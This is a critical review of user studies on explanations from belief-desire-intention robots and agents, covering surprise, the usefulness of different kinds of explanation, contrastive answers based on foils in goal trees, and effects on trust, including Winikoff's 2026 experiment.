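The user in the SAM story is surprised by the ticket and asks for an explanation. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested whether surprise makes people want an explanation. They asked 33 people from several academic institutions to imagine a kitchen robot. In one scenario, the user tells the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The cups are on a table near the robot, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

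Participants answered questions about at least three such scenarios. For each one, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

They also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation, again from 1 to 5:

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
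|---|---|
| The key facts behind the robot's current plan | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues reported the averages and spread of the ratings but no tests of the differences between averages, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The gap between the key facts and the high-level goal is too large to dismiss as chance. The goal's low score may not conflict with the earlier studies in which people liked goals, because those studies usually gave the goal directly above the action, which may be informative. A user who has just told the robot to load the cups, however, learns nothing from hearing that it wants to load the cups.

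People found the key facts more useful than the extensive list, although both consist of beliefs. It therefore seems to matter which beliefs an explanation includes, as well as whether it includes any. That is a problem for Winikoff's full explanations, which give every factor the method finds. Valuings were not among the six kinds of explanation, so the study does not show whether people would have rated them above the key facts.

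Wang and colleagues used their results to design a robot that decides when to explain its actions. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it doesn't keep explaining the same thing. A robot that starts with empty lists will explain everything once, which could be tiresome, but a programmer can add the obvious sequences beforehand.

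### Preference and understanding

People can like an explanation without learning much from it. The SAM survey measured comprehensibility by how far respondents agreed with the statement "I understand this explanation". The researchers did not check whether respondents did understand, for example by asking what SAM would do if a bicycle was available or if walking was quicker than the bus.

A preference for an explanation also doesn't show that it leads to appropriate trust. SAM's explanation gives speed as what matters most to a user who usually walks or cycles, which may be wrong. Some respondents may have liked the valuing because it revealed a questionable assumption that the user could then correct, and others because it made the purchase sound considerate. Both groups would have ranked it highly, but the second reaction could lead a user to trust SAM too much. Respondents did report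 how much they trusted SAM, and their answers correlated moderately with their trust in technology generally.

Explanations can also affect what people do in ways their preferences would not predict. In a later study that Winikoff and Sidorenko describe, Kaptein and colleagues (2019) gave 48 children with diabetes a health-support system for about three months. The system explained its suggestions with a belief, a goal or an emotion. The only significant result was that children who received explanations did the suggested tasks less often. One possible reason is that they read what a task was meant to teach, decided they already knew it and skipped it. If so, the explanations informed the children's choices without achieving what the designers wanted.

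Abdulrahman and colleagues studied a virtual adviser that helped university students manage stress. Explanations that combined beliefs and goals did not significantly change the students' intention to follow its recommendation to join a study group, which the researchers attributed to the length of the explanations. Winikoff's surveys did not include a group that received no explanation, so they could not show whether an explanation was better than none. He made that comparison in 2026 and found no clear benefit from explaining.

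## Contrastive answers and the effect of explanations on trust

The 2023 survey about SAM, the smartphone assistant that buys an unrequested bus ticket, also measured trust. Respondents rated their agreement with the sentence "I trust SAM because it can provide me a relevant explanation" from 1 to 7. They also answered 11 questions about their trust in technology in general. People with more trust in technology tended to trust SAM more, though the correlation was moderate (Spearman's ρ = 0.46, 74 people).

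Winikoff and Sidorenko found the moderate correlation between background trust and trust in SAM encouraging. If background trust had determined people's trust in SAM, they argued, explanations could have had little or no effect on it. But a correlation shows only whether the same people score high on both measures. An explanation that raised everyone's trust by one point would leave the correlation unchanged, so even a perfect correlation would not rule out an effect. A moderate correlation does not suggest an effect either. All the respondents saw the same five explanations, so differences in what they read cannot account for the remaining variation in their trust.

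The trust question also combined two claims, that the person trusted SAM and that the explanations were the reason, so someone who trusted SAM for another reason had no clear way to answer. The paper is also inconsistent about the order of the questions. The questions about technology come after those about SAM in the description of the survey, but before them in the discussion, where the paper concludes that background trust influences trust in SAM and not the reverse. In his 2026 study, Winikoff asked about technology first and found similar correlations, 0.52 for a robot that makes pancakes and 0.38 for a rescue drone, so the order is unlikely to have produced the 2023 result.

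### Using the foil as a filter

The 2026 study also tested a new, contrastive kind of answer. People who ask "why did you do X?" often mean "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is an alternative they had in mind, called the foil. Winikoff extended his method to answer such questions by removing from the full explanation any reason that applies equally to both actions, since it cannot explain why the agent did one and not the other.

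The method finds both actions in the goal tree and then the lowest goal that lies above both. This is where their paths divide, so the method keeps the reasons for the choice made there. It removes the desires, conditions and choices that belong to goals further up. Formally, it replaces the test "N is an ancestor of X", meaning that N lies above X in the tree, with a narrower one:

ancest_F(N, X) = ancest(N, X) ∧ ¬ancest(N, F)

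This is true only of goals above X but not above F. When the method collects valuings and the failed conditions of other options, it also includes the goal where the paths divide.

Contrastive answers also leave out the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing the agent did that they hadn't expected, so the steps before it need no explanation.

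Take the earlier example in which Jo gets his own staff card on the way to the kitchen. The full explanation has six factors. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the paths divide at the goal of getting a staff card, and two factors remain:

| Factor | Where it comes from | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| I had my own card. | the action itself | yes |
| I preferred using my own card to borrowing one. | the choice of card | yes |
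| I wanted kitchen coffee. | a goal above both actions | no |
| A staff card was available. | the condition for the kitchen option | no |
| Ann was out. | the choice of where to get coffee | no |
| I preferred the kitchen's coffee to the shop's. | the choice of where to get coffee | no |

The foil determines how much the answer shrinks. If the person instead asks why Jo got his own card rather than going to the shop, the paths divide at the top of the tree, so all six factors remain under the same definition. These include Ann's absence and Jo's preference for his own card, which don't help explain why he chose the kitchen over the shop. The filter removes reasons above the point where the paths divide, but it can leave irrelevant ones at or below that point.

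### Questions without a stated foil

If the person simply asks "why did you do X?", the method considers every valid foil and keeps any factor that at least one of them would keep:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for every valid foil f

Ideally, a valid foil would be any action the agent could have done instead of X. Checking this would mean searching through possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. X and the foil must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first step of its option.

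By this test, getting Jo's own card has three valid foils: borrowing a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and going to the shop. The shop foil keeps all six factors, so the combined answer to a plain "why?" is the full explanation. Walking to the kitchen has no valid foil because it is the second step of the kitchen option. Taken literally, the formula returns an empty answer in this case, so a working system would need to fall back on the full explanation.

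Ex-Plan, Davies and Esfandiari's method for AgentSpeak programs, requires the person to name the foil. It looks for a plan that would have produced the foil and lists the conditions that this plan needed but the actual plan did not. It then searches the log for the last event that made each condition false. In their example, a household robot orders beer instead of getting one from the fridge, and Ex-Plan traces this to when the robot stopped believing there was beer there. Winikoff's method would give the missing beer as the reason but would not identify the event in the log. However, if both plans were usable, Ex-Plan cannot explain why the agent preferred one, whereas Winikoff's method uses valuings for this. Davies and Esfandiari ran Ex-Plan on three scripted scenarios and did not test it with users.

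### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff used 1,000 random goal trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five and two to five branches below each goal, roughly matching a pancake-making tree used by Broekens and colleagues. For each action, a program generated a run that included it, then compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number that remained for each valid foil.

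The contrastive filter can only shorten an explanation, but it removed more from longer ones. As full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same size. Contrastive answers were also shorter than full explanations in two existing trees, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics application.

The saving would probably be smaller in a real program than in the random trees. Actions in the trees had preconditions but no results, so no action could bring about the precondition of a later one. In a real program, actions often do this, and the method then leaves those preconditions out of the full explanation, which makes it shorter. The test also used one specific foil at a time, so it does not show how much shorter the answer to a plain "why?" would be.

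### The 2026 experiment

To test whether people benefit from the shorter answers, Winikoff recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. He randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about each of two systems, a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Software generated the explanations from a goal tree, and a person put them into English.

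Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one of two attention checks for agreement with absurd statements. Winikoff excluded another 27 because their trust ratings after individual scenarios differed too much from their ratings of the system as a whole. That left 104 people, about 35 per group. The second exclusion removed a fifth of the remaining responses based on trust, the outcome the study was measuring. It could have excluded careful participants whose trust changed between scenarios, and the paper does not report the results with these 27 people included.

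At the end, all 104 participants saw the full and contrastive answers for each scenario side by side and chose between them. The results varied by scenario:

| What the system did | Contrastive answer | Main additions in the full answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were at home. | It had not collected them yet and wanted to make pancakes. | contrastive (p = 0.002) |
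| Robot mixed them by hand | It had no mixer. | It wanted to make the mix and the pancakes. | contrastive (p < 0.001) |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula. | The first side was ready. | full (p = 0.004) |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station. | Its battery was low. | full (p < 0.001) |
| Drone gave supplies to a responder | It was with the responder and holding undelivered supplies. | It had a task, enough charge and no new requests. | no significant preference |
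| Drone flew to the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot. | It had a task, enough charge and no new requests. | no significant preference |

Winikoff suggests that some of the foils did not match what participants had in mind. The foil for using the spatula was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the answer explained the choice of tool. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have wanted to know that the first side was ready.

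The same explanation fits the charging station scenario even better. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so the obvious question is why it left to charge. The contrastive answer explained why it flew to the station instead of charging straight away, and didn't mention the low battery. Only two of the six contrastive answers named their foil, so in the other four scenarios participants had to guess which question the answer addressed. Winikoff advises designers to let users state the foil.

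### Trust with and without explanations

After the three scenarios for each system, participants answered six questions about their trust in it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median scores were:

| Group | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanations | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanations | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper gives the medians for full explanations in both orders, but they are the lowest in either order. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation.

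The result for the robot is more convincing than the one for the drone. Only the robot's result would remain significant after a correction for comparing three pairs of groups. Winikoff applied this correction when he compared explanations with no explanations, but not here. The drone's full explanations also mistakenly described a task to guide the responder in two scenarios where its job was to deliver supplies. The contrastive answers did not contain this error, so participants who noticed it may have trusted the drone less when they saw the full explanations.

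After each scenario, participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. Participants given contrastive explanations were more confident that it had than those given full ones in two scenarios, when the robot collected the ingredients and when it mixed them by hand. They also reported understanding the decision better when the robot mixed by hand (p = 0.041), but not in the other five scenarios.

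Compared with no explanation, full explanations reduced confidence that the system had acted correctly when the robot used the spatula and when the drone went to charge (p = 0.010 and 0.012). These are the two scenarios in which people preferred the full answer to the contrastive one, so people can favour an explanation that makes them doubt a correct decision. This evidence is fairly weak, because a further correction for testing six scenarios would raise both p-values slightly above 0.05.

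Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none. Median trust was lower with full explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also does not show that explanations have no benefit, because with about 35 people per group, it had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

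The comparison with the group that saw no explanation has another problem. Before each set of questions about trust and correctness, the other two groups answered nine questions about the explanation, including whether it showed how accurate the system was. Evaluating the explanation may have made them more critical of the system, whatever the explanation contained.

None of the twelve explanations contained a valuing, although people in the SAM survey liked valuings most. The software adds a valuing whenever an agent chooses between usable options, so the robot and the drone presumably had no such choices. Their full explanations consisted of beliefs and desires, a combination that ranked near the bottom in 2023. The experiment therefore did not test whether an explanation with a valuing would earn more trust than no explanation.

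It also leaves open whether explanations lead to appropriate trust, which was Winikoff's original aim. The robot and the drone acted sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was always better, and an explanation that only reassured people would have done well. A test of appropriate trust would also need scenarios in which the agent decides badly, such as one where a drone abandons a responder even though the drone's battery is nearly full. In those scenarios, a good explanation should lower people's trust.

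### Length as a possible cause

Winikoff suspects that explanations reduce trust and confidence when they are too long or complex, but his own data give this little support. Participants rated the level of detail as too little, about right or too much, and also rated the explanations' quality. Neither rating differed significantly between full and contrastive explanations in any scenario. The full explanations were also not very long, containing three to seven factors.

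Irrelevant detail may matter more than length. A robot that explains its mixing by saying it wants to make pancakes tells readers something they already know, and they may wonder why. This would be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that people had little use for a robot's high-level goal. But it would not explain the lower confidence about the charging drone, because the drone's full explanation included the low battery.

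Whatever the cause, Winikoff concludes that adding explanations to a system carries some risk. He advises developers to test them repeatedly with representative users, because people's reactions are hard to predict.

### Evidence from other studies

Winikoff sees a similar effect in an experiment that Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) reported in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*. Each diabetic child alternated between getting explanations and getting none, and the children did fewer of the suggested tasks when they got explanations. Kaptein (2020) noted in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that the result went against earlier research and work on teaching.

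The study of children lasted for months and measured their behaviour, so it is more realistic than a survey about imaginary robots. But following a suggestion is different from trusting the system that makes it, since a child may skip a familiar quiz and still trust the system completely.

*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) used package-delivery drones to compare three ways of choosing what to explain: a fixed filter, an adaptive filter, and an adaptive filter with contrastive explanations. According to Winikoff and Sidorenko, people understood the drones better with the adaptive filter and contrastive explanations than with the fixed filter. That comparison changed both the filter and the type of explanation, so it does not show that contrast alone caused the improvement. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust.

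Winikoff and Sidorenko suggested that background trust might have hidden an effect in that study. This is possible because large differences between people make a small effect harder to detect. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring background trust beforehand and adjusting for it. The 2026 study measured it but did not adjust for it when comparing groups.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. The researchers trained simulated cars by trial and error to prioritise different things, such as speed or changing lanes. Participants watched a car and then judged which of two things it prioritised more. Some saw videos comparing the result of the car's action with that of its second choice. Others saw bar charts of its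 expected rewards, or both the videos and the charts.

In an experiment with 115 people, those who saw both charts and videos answered correctly 64% of the time, compared with 45% for those who saw only charts, 42% for those who saw only videos and 31% for those who saw neither. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation. They again gave the most correct answers with the combination, but 53% ranked it last, while 57% ranked the videos first.

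Winikoff considers this the same result as his own, because in both studies people did not consistently prefer the explanation that worked better. However, the fuller explanation worked better in Amitai and colleagues' study, and the shorter one in Winikoff's. Amitai and colleagues checked whether people's answers about the car were correct, while Winikoff asked how much people trusted the system and whether they felt they understood it.
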